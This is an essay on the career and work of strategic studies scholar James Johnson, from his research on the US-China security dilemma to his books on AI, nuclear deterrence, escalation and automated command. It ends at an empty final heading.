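# James Johnson: a career studying AI and nuclear weapons

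## From finance to research on US-China military rivalry, to 2018

James Samuel Johnson is a British scholar of strategic studies, the study of how states threaten and use force. He teaches at the University of Aberdeen and writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects nuclear weapons policy, especially the way leaders judge threats in a crisis. The university lists the US Department of Defense and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group among the bodies he advises.

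Johnson attended Queen Elizabeth's School in Barnet, north London, from 1987 to 1994. *OE in high places*, QE Barnet's profile of him as a former pupil, says he then spent twenty years in the financial sector before moving into academia. He told the school that finance had shaped his understanding of global affairs, and that "careers rarely follow a straight line". Twenty years from 1994 runs to 2014, but the notes to his first book, *The US-China Military & Defense Relationship during the Obama Presidency* (2018), cite web pages on American policy in Asia that he consulted in May 2012. Either he studied while still working or the school's figure is rounded.

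Johnson took a master's degree in Asia-Pacific studies and is fluent in Mandarin, according to his publisher. He complains that American analysts of China's armed forces make too little use of Chinese sources. In January 2017 the University of Leicester awarded him a PhD in politics and international relations for *The U.S.-China Military and Defence Relationship during the First Obama Administration*, a thesis he wrote under Andrew Futter and David Strachan-Morris.

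### The security dilemma

The thesis and the book both apply the idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. The historian Herbert Butterfield explained the psychology behind it. A government knows that it means no harm, but its rival cannot see into its mind and so can never be as sure of that. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, worked out that the problem gets worse when attack is easier and cheaper than defence, and when observers cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

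The DF-21D is a Chinese ballistic missile for hitting ships at sea, with a range of at least 1,500 km. Chinese planners see it as a defensive weapon that would keep American aircraft carriers away if war broke out over Taiwan, which Beijing regards as its own territory. American planners see a threat to the ships they rely on to meet their promises to Japan and other allies, so they strengthen their missile defences in the region and plan for early strikes deep inside China, which they also call defence. Chinese planners then worry that the interceptors might stop some of China's nuclear missiles as well, and look for warheads that can get past them. Each side ends up with more weapons and more reason to fear the other, even if neither wanted a war.

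Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation whose damage would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. To retaliate, China has long relied on a fairly small force, some of which has to survive a first strike and then get through American defences. Strategic stability means that nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first or enter an arms race. Crisis stability, one part of this, means that neither side feels pressed during a crisis to strike before the other does.

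Inadvertent escalation happens when a state takes a step that it considers minor but its adversary sees as crossing a serious threshold. For example, China's newer DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American commander who bombs a launcher to protect an aircraft carrier may unknowingly destroy part of China's nuclear force. A strike on a headquarters or a radar carries the same risk if the site also belongs to China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links that deliver warnings and orders to nuclear forces.

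### From the thesis to the book

The thesis covers Barack Obama's first term, from 2009 to 2013. Johnson argued that the security dilemma shaped how Washington judged China and responded militarily, and that those responses then made relations noticeably worse. American officials had inferred Beijing's intentions from its capabilities, assuming that China planned to do whatever its weapons could do.

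The book extends the argument through the rest of Obama's presidency, focusing on the "pivot" to Asia, the shift of American attention and forces that his administration announced in late 2011. Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, planned to raise the share of American naval forces in the region from 50 to 60 per cent. Johnson sees a paradox in that a policy meant to deter a rising China encouraged it to behave more assertively. In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, he mostly reports this as the view of the pivot's critics, but the chapter's abstract states more bluntly that the pivot antagonised Beijing "unnecessarily (and even inadvertently)".

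Four case studies follow. One concerns "anti-access" forces, which would keep the American military at a distance. Another covers the networks of satellites, radars and data links that let a missile force find its targets. American forces rely heavily on these networks, and Chinese military writers have described them as an enemy's "eyes, ears, brain and nervous system". As China builds its own, it becomes vulnerable in the same way, which gives each side a reason to disable the other's first. In the chapter on anti-ship missiles, Johnson points out that even inaccurate ones could do damage, because American ships would use up their interceptors on them and have none left for the next attack. In the last case study, on nuclear weapons, he argues that China has been drifting from a force that only retaliates towards one it could use at any stage of a war to deny an enemy victory.

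He also claims that studying the cases together reveals connections that studies of one kind of weapon at a time would miss. For example, Chinese data links worried American analysts mainly because of the missiles those links could guide.

### The anti-access case

The Pentagon distinguishes anti-access forces, which stop or delay an enemy on its way into a region, from area-denial forces, which hinder it once it is there. American planners group China's missiles, submarines, air defences and anti-satellite weapons under the joint label A2/AD and often speak of an A2/AD strategy. Johnson points out that the label is American; official Chinese military texts seldom use it.

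His evidence on the American side comes from Pentagon reports, testimony to Congress and think-tank studies. Admiral Robert Willard, who then led American forces in the Pacific, testified in 2011 that parts of China's modernisation "appear designed to challenge our freedom of action". A 2010 study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, went further and described a deliberate Chinese approach designed specifically to keep American forces away. In 2012 the Pentagon reported that China was seeking the ability to threaten ships as far out as the "second island chain", a line through Guam some 3,000 km from its coast, and that this would give Beijing "pre-emptive and coercive options". Johnson objects to the order in which analysts reasoned. They started from the range of a missile, asked what mission an American commander would give it, and concluded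 that China had a strategy for that mission, aimed at the United States. They used Chinese texts afterwards, to fill gaps.

He then compares these readings with Chinese doctrine. *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military textbook, is based on "active defence", the principle of striking only after the enemy has struck. Johnson acknowledges that the textbook also distinguishes the first shot in politics from the first shot in battle. A country that violates China's sovereignty has in effect fired the political first shot, so Chinese forces may fire first in battle. The textbook does not explain how commanders would keep such a campaign under control.

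A better argument for Johnson's view is the lack of evidence that China had a worked-out anti-access doctrine. Such a doctrine should have left traces in weapons purchases, exercises and the military press, and he finds few. China seldom sent out its submarines, a core part of any such strategy, to signal deterrence. He gives one possible exception, from 2006, when a Chinese submarine surfaced near the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

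Johnson offers competent analysts some excuse for reasoning this way. Major weapons take decades to develop, so planners have to guess at future intentions, and those guesses affect how they see the present. China is also secretive about its forces. Washington limited its own knowledge of China's space programme, which has both civilian and military uses, by restricting NASA and the White House science office from working with China.

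All this led to Air-Sea Battle, a Pentagon concept for defeating anti-access forces, partly through early strikes deep inside China. Johnson thinks it implicitly cast China as an aggressor, and he shows that Chinese readers noticed. Fan Gaoyue, a senior Chinese officer, wrote in 2011 that if the United States developed Air-Sea Battle, China's forces would have to develop an answer to it. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published much the same view that year.

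### Misperception or a real conflict?

Johnson holds that a security dilemma requires three things: no authority above states, a build-up of arms, and no aggressive intent on either side. The first two are nearly always present, so whether this is a security dilemma depends on the third. If either government does mean harm, there is no dilemma, only a conflict of interests that one or both sides have understood correctly. He also warns against treating arms races and mistrust as proof of a dilemma, since they can result from one but can also have other causes.

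In the anti-access chapter, however, Johnson says he is setting aside the burden of proving whether Beijing intends to exclude the United States from parts of the Western Pacific, so that he can concentrate on the assumptions American analysts made. He allows that many of their conclusions look reasonable and accurate. The chapter therefore shows that the analysts had weak grounds for their belief, but it doesn't show that the belief was false, which would be necessary to call it a misperception.

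His material on Taiwan complicates this argument. By his own account, Chinese strategists value anti-ship missiles mainly for keeping the United States out of a war over the island, so that unification happens on Beijing's terms. He quotes a Chinese naval officer as saying that the missiles are only for Taiwan's independence forces and their supporters. An American analyst who said that China built these weapons with American carriers in mind would have been right. Here the two governments seem to understand each other fairly well and to want incompatible things. Johnson still treats the case as a security dilemma because, he argues, China is using offensive means for defensive ends. But if taking control of Taiwan counts as defence, very little would count as aggression, and the condition about intent would exclude almost no cases.

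The evidence may not be able to separate the two explanations. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whom Johnson cites, expected China to try to push the United States out of Asia. On that view too, Washington would respond to Chinese missiles and Beijing would respond to Air-Sea Battle. Fan's warning is what one would expect from either a frightened state or an ambitious one. The missing doctrine helps Johnson against the claim that China already had a coherent strategy, but a government can want a rival gone well before its officers have worked out how to do it. Johnson's theory chapter mentions a test that might distinguish the explanations, in which one side makes a reassuring move and watches how the other responds, but he doesn't apply it in the anti-access chapter.

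The public reports and testimony used as sources were written partly to win money from Congress, and they may differ from what officials believed in private. Johnson acknowledges in a note that China's armed forces keep their operational doctrine classified, so the Chinese texts he wishes American analysts had read more closely are mostly textbooks, official white papers and the military press.

In the nuclear chapter, Johnson does something close to what he faults the Pentagon for. He infers a "de facto" shift towards nuclear war-fighting largely from hardware: mobile launchers, missiles with several warheads, the DF-26, and new submarines and bombers. Official Chinese policy still ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and he concedes that only a few Chinese strategists had openly argued for a change. He also cites Chinese texts, including a recent edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*,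 which he reads as allowing China to launch before an incoming nuclear attack lands. He says he is not claiming that Beijing has adopted a war-fighting doctrine or will formally do so. Still, if weapons are decent evidence of where Chinese nuclear posture is heading, it is hard to see why American analysts were wrong to treat them as evidence about anti-access strategy.

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Five scholars praise it on the jacket, but one of them, George Christou, edits the series in which it appeared, and Johnson thanks three of the others in the preface for their help. Publication in journals is a better check on the work. Johnson had already published the anti-access study in *The Pacific Review*, and the University of Aberdeen lists versions of the network and nuclear chapters in *Comparative Strategy* and *Asian Security*.

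AI is only a small part of this work. Johnson mentions a Chinese institute, founded in late 2016, for research on robotics, AI and unmanned systems, and he predicts that China will soon challenge the American lead in AI. In the preface, which he signed in Leicester in 2017, he lists AI, cyberspace and autonomous systems among the newer interests that influenced the book. His first articles on AI followed in 2019.

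## The turn to AI in Monterey and Dublin, 2018-2021

After his doctorate, Johnson took a postdoctoral fellowship in Monterey, California, at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which works on the spread of nuclear and other weapons. He then moved to Ireland as an assistant professor in the School of Law and Government at Dublin City University. While there, he was also a non-resident fellow of the Modern War Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point. The Belfer Center's biography lists all three posts without dates. Johnson gave Monterey as his affiliation in an article published on 25 February 2020 in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, volume 14, issue 1, and the Monterey centre still described him as its fellow on 1 May, when it announced *Dr. Strangelove Redux?*. By 18 February 2021, he was uploading papers to Dublin City University's research archive. A speaker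 profile for a US Strategic Command symposium in 2021, *Dr. James Johnson*, lists him as a Dublin assistant professor in the text and an Aberdeen lecturer in the job title, so he probably changed jobs around then. The start date of the Monterey post and both dates of the West Point fellowship remain unclear.

He was already writing about AI in 2019, when the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, published his paper on AI and strategic stability in *The 2019 UK PONI Papers*. The new subject was related to his earlier work on China, which had been about the security dilemma. The worst case it considered was a conventional attack that unintentionally hit nuclear forces. AI was another technology that could make a rival's conventional weapons look like a threat to the nuclear arsenal.

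In his February 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, Johnson says that AI "does not exist in a vacuum" and would probably change little on its own. He calls it a force multiplier. Before AI arrived, combat was already getting faster and armed forces were mixing their nuclear and conventional systems, and he thinks both trends would have continued without it. He adds that a state's beliefs about its rival's AI may matter as much as what the AI can do.

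### How AI could threaten nuclear forces

A state hides part of its nuclear arsenal in submarines or on trucks that keep moving, so that it can be sure of retaliating. Finding these weapons means searching a huge area and sifting a great deal of data. Johnson expected machine learning to speed up the sifting. Software would combine readings from many scattered sensors, pick out a launcher and pass its position to a missile before the truck moved. A government that thought its rival could do this would stop trusting its arsenal to survive a first strike, and in a crisis it might fire early for fear of losing the weapons.

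Submarines are the harder target, and experts disagreed about whether drones could find them. The US Navy was testing Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship for tracking submarines, and some analysts thought such vessels could make the oceans transparent. Others replied that drones' sensors were unlikely to detect a deeply submerged submarine, that batteries limit a drone's range, and that even a large swarm would almost certainly miss missile submarines because they patrol such vast areas. John Gower, a British rear admiral, thought a fairly even spread of sensors might be enough, without covering the whole ocean. Drones could also wait in the narrow waters that submarines pass through after leaving port.

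Johnson doesn't settle this, because he thinks the mere belief that submarines had become findable would be destabilising. That is plausible for China, which has few missile submarines and might fear American underwater drones even if the Americans had programmed them to follow only attack submarines. But the claim is hard to test, because even technology that doesn't work would be destabilising if somebody worried about it. It needs evidence of how much anybody did worry, and Johnson concedes that checking the scenario would require a better understanding of Chinese thinking.

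Swarms of drones feature in many of his scenarios. One cheap drone poses little danger to an F-35 fighter, but hundreds might overwhelm air defences, even on China's heavily defended coast. They could search for launchers, jam radars to clear a path for missiles, or hunt submarines. They could also protect a state by forming a wall that absorbs incoming missiles. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, warned of "use-them-or-lose-them" situations and of competition pushing armed forces to deploy such weapons before they were safe. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that his country would not let a machine decide to kill, but that a rival willing to do so might test this restraint.

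Hypersonic glide weapons fly very fast and can change course. If Chinese officers detected one leaving the United States, they would not know whether it was heading for China, what its target was or whether it carried a nuclear warhead. Johnson expected AI to help steer these weapons and to help defenders spot them sooner. Earlier warning might reassure Chinese leaders that their forces could survive, but it might also present them with an ambiguous threat earlier in a conflict.

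A cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could disable a nuclear force without damaging its missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, Johnson argues that AI would reduce the labour and skill intruders need to find weak points in a network. They might then corrupt communications or even gain control of weapons. He cites a much less serious precedent from 2011, when malware infected the systems controlling American Predator and Reaper drones from a base in Nevada. Attackers could also tamper with the data a system learns from so that it later misses what it should catch, a technique called "data poisoning". AI would help defenders too, by noticing unusual behaviour on a network. But the victim of an intrusion can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, and Johnson reports that Chinese analysts regard even espionage inside their NC3 as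 highly escalatory.

All of this gets worse as combat speeds up. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs helped wipe a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Johnson points out that an authority can impose fail-safes on financial markets, but none can impose them on two armed forces whose machines are reacting to each other. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, already have less than three minutes to assess a first warning. Johnson expects the temptation to automate retaliation to be strongest for the governments least sure that their weapons would survive an attack, and he names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia.

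### When advice becomes decision

*Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, another of Johnson's 2020 articles, turns from weapons to the people who command them. An AI decision-support system analyses information and suggests assessments or actions to a human who formally decides. Pre-delegation means authorising a subordinate or a machine in advance to use force under set conditions. Johnson wrote that nuclear-armed states generally agreed not to pre-delegate nuclear decisions to machines, and he thought commanders were unlikely to do so knowingly. He worried that decision-support systems could bring them close to pre-delegation without anyone choosing it.

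Johnson did not assume that AI would be very capable. He reported that most researchers put human-level general AI at least several decades away, and he expected strategy to remain a human activity for the foreseeable future. Programs from the AI company DeepMind had beaten a champion at the board game Go in 2016 and a leading player of the real-time war game StarCraft II in 2019, using moves that people were unlikely to make. Johnson doubted that such programs would cope with anything as messy as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Almost no real data exists on nuclear attacks, so engineers would also have to train an early-warning system on simulations. But he thought that officers who watched software win war games would come to rate its judgement as highly as their own, or higher.

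The rest of the argument is psychological. People are slow to trust an algorithm, but they trust it more as it proves reliable, and then tend to accept its recommendations even when there is evidence that it's wrong, which is called automation bias. People also tend to obey authority figures, and a machine that seems cleverer than its operator may start to look like one. And they make less effort when they share a task, even with a machine, so keeping a human in the loop doesn't remove the problem. During the 2003 Iraq war, crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles fired on friendly aircraft, and army investigators found that automation bias had played a part. But Johnson also notes research in which people trained to understand the bias made fewer errors of certain kinds.

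He also denies that a sharp line separates tactical and strategic uses of AI. Software that sorts satellite images is meant only to support decisions, but if leaders have a few minutes and little other information, its output may determine what they think is happening. The Pentagon said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that it would pursue technology to speed up strategic decisions. Its research agency, DARPA, had already developed RAID, a program for predicting an enemy force's movements five hours ahead, which did better than human planners in early tests.

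Johnson thinks such software would be bad at reading signals. In a crisis, a government often wants to show that it is willing to fight but would rather not. A program that pursues a fixed military goal might mistake this for preparation to attack, or send the wrong signal itself. Leaders could also trust its predictions too much and take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

He also lists benefits, including better-protected networks, fewer mistakes from fatigue and possibly more time for leaders to decide. In the abstract he writes that decision-support tools "will be fundamentally destabilizing", but in the body of the article he calls them "not necessarily destabilizing". His evidence supports the second version, because most of the harm he describes depends on planners treating the tools as a cure for human failings.

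### Authoritarian states and outsiders

Johnson expects authoritarian governments to automate nuclear command more readily than democracies. A ruler who fears a coup may prefer a machine to a long chain of officers, because it keeps nuclear decisions within a small trusted circle. In democracies, he expects public opinion, allies and settled relations between politicians and the military to slow automation. But he found no clear evidence that China was using AI in its nuclear command, control and communications, planned to do so, or had pre-delegated launch authority down the chain of command.

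The best-known precedent is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz describe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). It monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official, so a person still took the last step. It is also weak evidence for the claim about regimes, because two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. Johnson conflates the type of government with the fear that an arsenal or its commanders would not survive a first strike, and only the fear accounts for both the Soviet system and the American proposal.

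Outsiders could also interfere by spreading false information. In 2017, American military personnel received fake alerts by phone and social media with instructions to leave South Korea. Johnson imagines someone posting fabricated satellite images during a crisis that show State A moving its mobile missile launchers. State B can't verify the images in time, its public demands a response, and it escalates because it believes it is about to be attacked. He asks whether early-warning systems should use information from social media at all.

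### Could an automated threat work?

A government might also automate retaliation deliberately, to frighten its rival. Johnson compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, which should win the game if the other driver sees it. Johnson argues that a government would struggle to prove before a crisis that its automated system was real, so it would lose flexibility and gain little deterrence.

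Schwartz and Horowitz think an automated threat could work, and that an aggressor could use it. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would invite ruinous retaliation. But the prospect of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from carrying out the threat unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

*Delegating Destruction* (2026) tests the idea in three survey experiments. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his forces there. One version leaves the launch decision to Putin and the other gives it to an AI system. Among 800 members of the British public, the automated version raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat by about 12 percentage points, and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 points.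 It also raised the share strongly opposed to defying Putin, from 10.9 per cent to 20 per cent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used less stark wording. Automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment tested both versions on 117 British members of parliament. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent either way. This doesn't fit well with a theory that automation works by making threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

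The survey also does not answer Johnson's objection. Its scenario said that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, so respondents did not have to judge whether it was. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that persuading a real adversary would be hard, because no state is likely to share its source code and any state could bluff. But they argue that public statements and intelligence could make the claim more credible, that recent advances in AI have made it technically plausible, and that a rival might back down without being certain.

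Johnson expects doubt about an automated system to make a crisis more dangerous, while Schwartz and Horowitz think that doubt may help make the threat effective. Johnson comes close to their position in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, where he allows that uncertainty about AI might make an adversary more cautious and so tempt governments to delegate. Neither side yet has evidence from a case in which the target had to work out for itself whether the system existed.

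Johnson, Schwartz and Horowitz agree that automated launch would be extremely dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Johnson on automation bias and speed, and they advise NATO countries not to build such a system. All three favour an agreement against automated launch, though they doubt that anyone could verify it. However, they worry about different governments. Johnson mostly has in mind a state that fears a first strike, or armed forces that gradually come to depend on software. Better protection for nuclear forces would reassure the fearful state, but it might not dissuade an aggressor who wanted automation in order to win.

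### Catalytic nuclear war

In Dublin Johnson returned to the problem of outsiders, writing about catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party sets off a war between nuclear states, deliberately or not. His article for the Modern War Institute, based on a longer one in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, opens with an incident from 2016. The website AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then made clear that the report was false.

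Cold War strategists feared a "catalytic war", in which a small nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and escape unharmed. This never happened, but in his article Johnson argues that digital technology makes something like it more plausible, because the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. Leaders receive more information than they can check, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) relies more on automation, and false material spreads easily. Under pressure, people fall back on quick, intuitive judgements and tend to see what they expect to see.

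In one of his scenarios, a group launches cyberattacks on two rival states so that each blames the other, and one of them strikes first. In another, a state hires hackers to plant a deepfake, a video fabricated with AI, in a second country's AI-assisted intelligence system. The video shows a third country's commanders plotting a first strike, and the second country attacks the third.

The 2016 incident supports part of this. A minister in a nuclear-armed state took a false news story seriously enough to answer it with a nuclear warning, and such a story can be faked without AI. But Johnson describes only a tweet and a denial, with no missiles going on alert. For a war to follow, a government would have to attack a nuclear power on information it had not verified. He thinks this is more likely in a crisis such as the one between India and Pakistan in 2019, though he grants that private diplomacy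 or detection software might expose a fake in time. Social media could even help by giving governments an independent check on their own warnings.

### *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*

Johnson (2021) brought these subjects together in a book, *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare*, which Manchester University Press published that September. He argues that AI will profoundly change how leaders think about deterrence and escalation, mainly as it is combined with other technologies such as drones, cyber weapons and data analysis. As in the articles, he wants to dispel the hype about AI and nuclear weapons, and his main concern is stability between the United States and China.

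The first of the book's three parts contains a primer on military AI and a chapter on the "second nuclear age", in which several nuclear powers compete instead of the Cold War's two sides. The second part covers the challenge to America's technological lead and the stability of a US-China crisis. The third has four case studies, largely on the topics of the 2020 articles: locating nuclear weapons, drone swarms and hypersonic weapons, AI and cyber security, and delegating strategic decisions to machines. The conclusion discusses managing AI.

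The reviews that the publisher quotes are favourable. Mark Grzegorzewski, writing in *Intelligence and National Security*, is the most specific about what was new in the book. He wrote that other books had covered technology and geopolitics, but Johnson also looked at how AI affects the collection and analysis of intelligence, and how this in turn affects a state's perceptions and actions.

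## Aberdeen and two books on nuclear risk and command, 2021-2024

By October 2021 Johnson was a lecturer in politics and international relations at Aberdeen. Some of his articles give his address as King's College, meaning Aberdeen's old campus rather than the London university. A bookseller's note to his January 2024 book still lists him as a lecturer. The university's announcement of an article from November 2024, headed *Dr James Johnson revisits stability-instability paradox in newly published article*, gives his title as Senior Lecturer and Director of Strategic Studies. The university also lists him as founder of its Strategic Studies Network and Strategic Studies Wargaming Club. He kept an honorary fellowship at Leicester and became a non-resident associate of Towards a Third Nuclear Age, a European-funded project on how advanced conventional weapons affect the nuclear order.

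### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Johnson's first big article from Aberdeen, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), dealt with much the same problem. It starts from a 1991 book by the political scientist Barry Posen, who asked how a conventional war could turn nuclear when neither side had planned it. Posen's three main causes were the security dilemma, the "fog of war" (the confusion and uncertainty of fighting) and offensive military doctrine. Johnson asks how AI changes each of them, and adds disinformation to the list.

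Johnson also uses Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", whose 44 rungs lead from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. The ladder helps two governments only if they roughly agree where each act belongs, and he thinks AI adds rungs that nobody has agreed on. For example, one side might consider it routine to spy on a computer network that carries both nuclear and conventional orders, while the other considers it grave.

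Johnson briefly sketches a case in which American and Chinese forces are already fighting near Taiwan with conventional weapons. Chinese missiles on trucks threaten American ships, so American commanders want to find the trucks and cut them off from their orders. AI could help with both by sorting sensor data and looking for weak points in the Chinese network. The Americans think they are protecting their fleet. But China keeps nuclear and conventional missiles together, so Chinese officers see a search that could also expose their nuclear launchers. If they raise their alert level, Washington may take this for unprovoked aggression, because governments often fail to see that a rival is reacting to something they did. This is the security dilemma in wartime, and AI leaves governments less time to notice the mistake.

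The fog of war makes the mistake harder to correct. Posen worried that leaders would lose control of their own forces, misread defensive moves and fear a surprise attack. Johnson thinks more sensors would give leaders more material than they could check, and that they would fall back on mental shortcuts. An American officer who sees Chinese launchers leaving their base might have minutes to decide whether the crews are hiding or preparing to fire.

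Military doctrine also encourages the United States and China to act early. American forces tend to target an enemy's command systems, and Johnson says both countries prefer to use cyberweapons pre-emptively. AI could make such plans more tempting by raising hopes of destroying a nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. Johnson also cites prospect theory, the psychological finding that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Chinese leaders who thought they were losing Taiwan might gamble, and if they also feared losing their nuclear weapons, they might use some while they still could.

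Disinformation can make escalation harder to stop. In 2018 people in Hawaii received a mistaken phone alert about an incoming missile, and Johnson imagines North Korea sending such alerts on purpose. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2019, doctored images spread during an Indian election campaign and fed calls for retaliation against Pakistan. In a war over Taiwan, a false report of a nuclear explosion could reach the public before either government had checked it, and leaders who had made public threats would find it hard to back down. Governments have some defences. Beijing censored online calls for war with the Philippines in 2016, when an international tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea.

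Most of this sequence could happen without AI. Mixed missile forces and early attacks on command networks don't require machine learning, and Posen had described the basic mechanism thirty years earlier. Johnson argues that AI makes the steps faster and more likely, but he can't measure by how much. He also concedes that nobody has tested how new disinformation techniques would work in a nuclear crisis.

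The article does offer evidence of what Chinese analysts fear, which his 2020 work mostly lacked. They tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections of budgets and deployments. They also worry that weapons such as the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which uses AI to find targets, would leave Chinese air-defence commanders too little time to respond. This supports Johnson's earlier view that beliefs about a weapon can matter as much as the weapon, though what analysts write in peacetime may be a poor guide to what leaders would do in a war.

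AI could also interrupt the sequence. Better early warning might let Chinese officers tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one, and image-recognition software could help check compliance with arms agreements using satellite pictures. Johnson proposed limits on AI in launch decisions and a ban on attacking a nuclear state's command, control and communications (NC3). He also favoured agreements in which each side gives up different things, since their forces differ. He thought governments still had a short time to act, because in 2021 no state had yet put AI into its nuclear command or launch systems.

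### *AI and the Bomb*

The article's model became the third of five chapters in *AI and the Bomb* (2023). The first two chapters cover strategic stability and deterrence, the fourth covers an "AI-security dilemma", and the fifth returns to catalytic nuclear war, the subject of his work in Dublin. The book opens with a fictional "flash war" in June 2025, in which China and the United States use nuclear weapons within two hours and millions die. Afterwards, nobody on either side can say exactly what happened.

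Johnson thinks the AI-security dilemma differs from the ordinary security dilemma in three ways. A sudden breakthrough could leave a rival far behind, so governments feel pressed to move first. Civilian technology can also look threatening, since data from commercial satellites could help an attacker. And private companies control much of this technology, so governments have to worry about what firms will do as well as other states. This last point adds to the 2021 model, in which nearly all the actors were governments, armed forces or people spreading false information.

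In *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the reviewer for *Arms Control Today* called Johnson's book the most important recent one about preventing nuclear war. The reviewer particularly valued his point that delegation to machines is a matter of degree, so keeping AI away from the launch button doesn't settle the matter. The reviewer also endorsed his dark conclusion that deterrence theory based on rational leaders looks "increasingly untenable", and recommended that other nuclear powers copy an American review of safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launch.

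The review has almost no criticism, but Johnson's broad use of "AI" deserves some. He uses the term as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, space systems, satellite navigation and 3D printing. The reviewer mentions this and notes that other well-known authors do the same. But because the definition already includes most of the other causes of nuclear risk, readers can't use it to find out what AI adds.

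Anna Nadibaidze, who reviewed the book in *International Affairs*, thought that it seemed written for theorists but that policymakers in nuclear states should read it. Erica and Shawn Lonergan (2025) reviewed it for *Perspectives on Politics*, an American political science journal.

Johnson sounded more hopeful in a seminar on the book at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* reports that he recommended better protection against cyberattacks, authentication codes to prevent an inadvertent launch, safeguards to contain errors, and talks between governments. He ended by saying that AI could also reduce the risks, for example by making human error less likely.

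That is close to what Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024, that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In June 2026 they returned to the question in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) and found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on some, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The Pentagon was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

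If they are right, the window that Johnson described in 2021 has stayed open longer than the tone of his book suggests. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. But the danger in Johnson's model doesn't depend on AI inside nuclear command. In his Taiwan case it comes from software that helps conventional forces find targets and plan strikes, and the Pentagon has been adopting AI for these tasks. Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons would not stop an American commander from using AI to find a Chinese launcher that happened to carry a nuclear warhead.

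### Why Johnson thinks a machine can't command

In *The AI Commander*, Johnson (2024) shifts his focus from how wars escalate to who runs them. In 2020 he had called AI a force multiplier, but here he argues that it can't be only that and will probably become a strategic actor, whether or not anyone intends it. The publisher's material includes praise from Scharre, from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, and from Andrew Futter, who supervised Johnson's doctorate.

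The argument about command comes mainly from an earlier article, *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022). The American military theorist John Boyd described decision-making as a loop in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Many officers take this to mean that the faster side wins. The Pentagon and writers in China's main military newspaper both want AI to speed up the loop. Johnson thinks they neglect orientation, the stage Boyd cared about most, when a commander draws on culture, experience and an understanding of the enemy to make sense of events.

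Johnson accepts that machine learning can help a commander observe. It uses patterns in past data to fill in what is missing, which works well for logistics or satellite navigation. But wars don't repeat themselves closely, and an enemy will try to break any pattern a program has learned. A person facing something new can guess at the best explanation, which logicians call abduction, and then revise the guess. Hunter and Bowen, in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make the same distinction and conclude that neither more data nor more computing power can solve the problem.

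Johnson also thinks much of command is political and moral. Somebody has to decide which interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when to seek peace instead of escalating, and he doubts that a programmer could write all the relevant values into a goal for a machine.

He overstates his conclusion when he writes that AI cannot reliably complement human commanders, let alone replace them. Elsewhere in the article he says that senior commanders would benefit from faster and richer information from the field. His argument is against giving machines the commander's judgement, and it doesn't rule out using them as assistants.

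### From adviser to strategic actor

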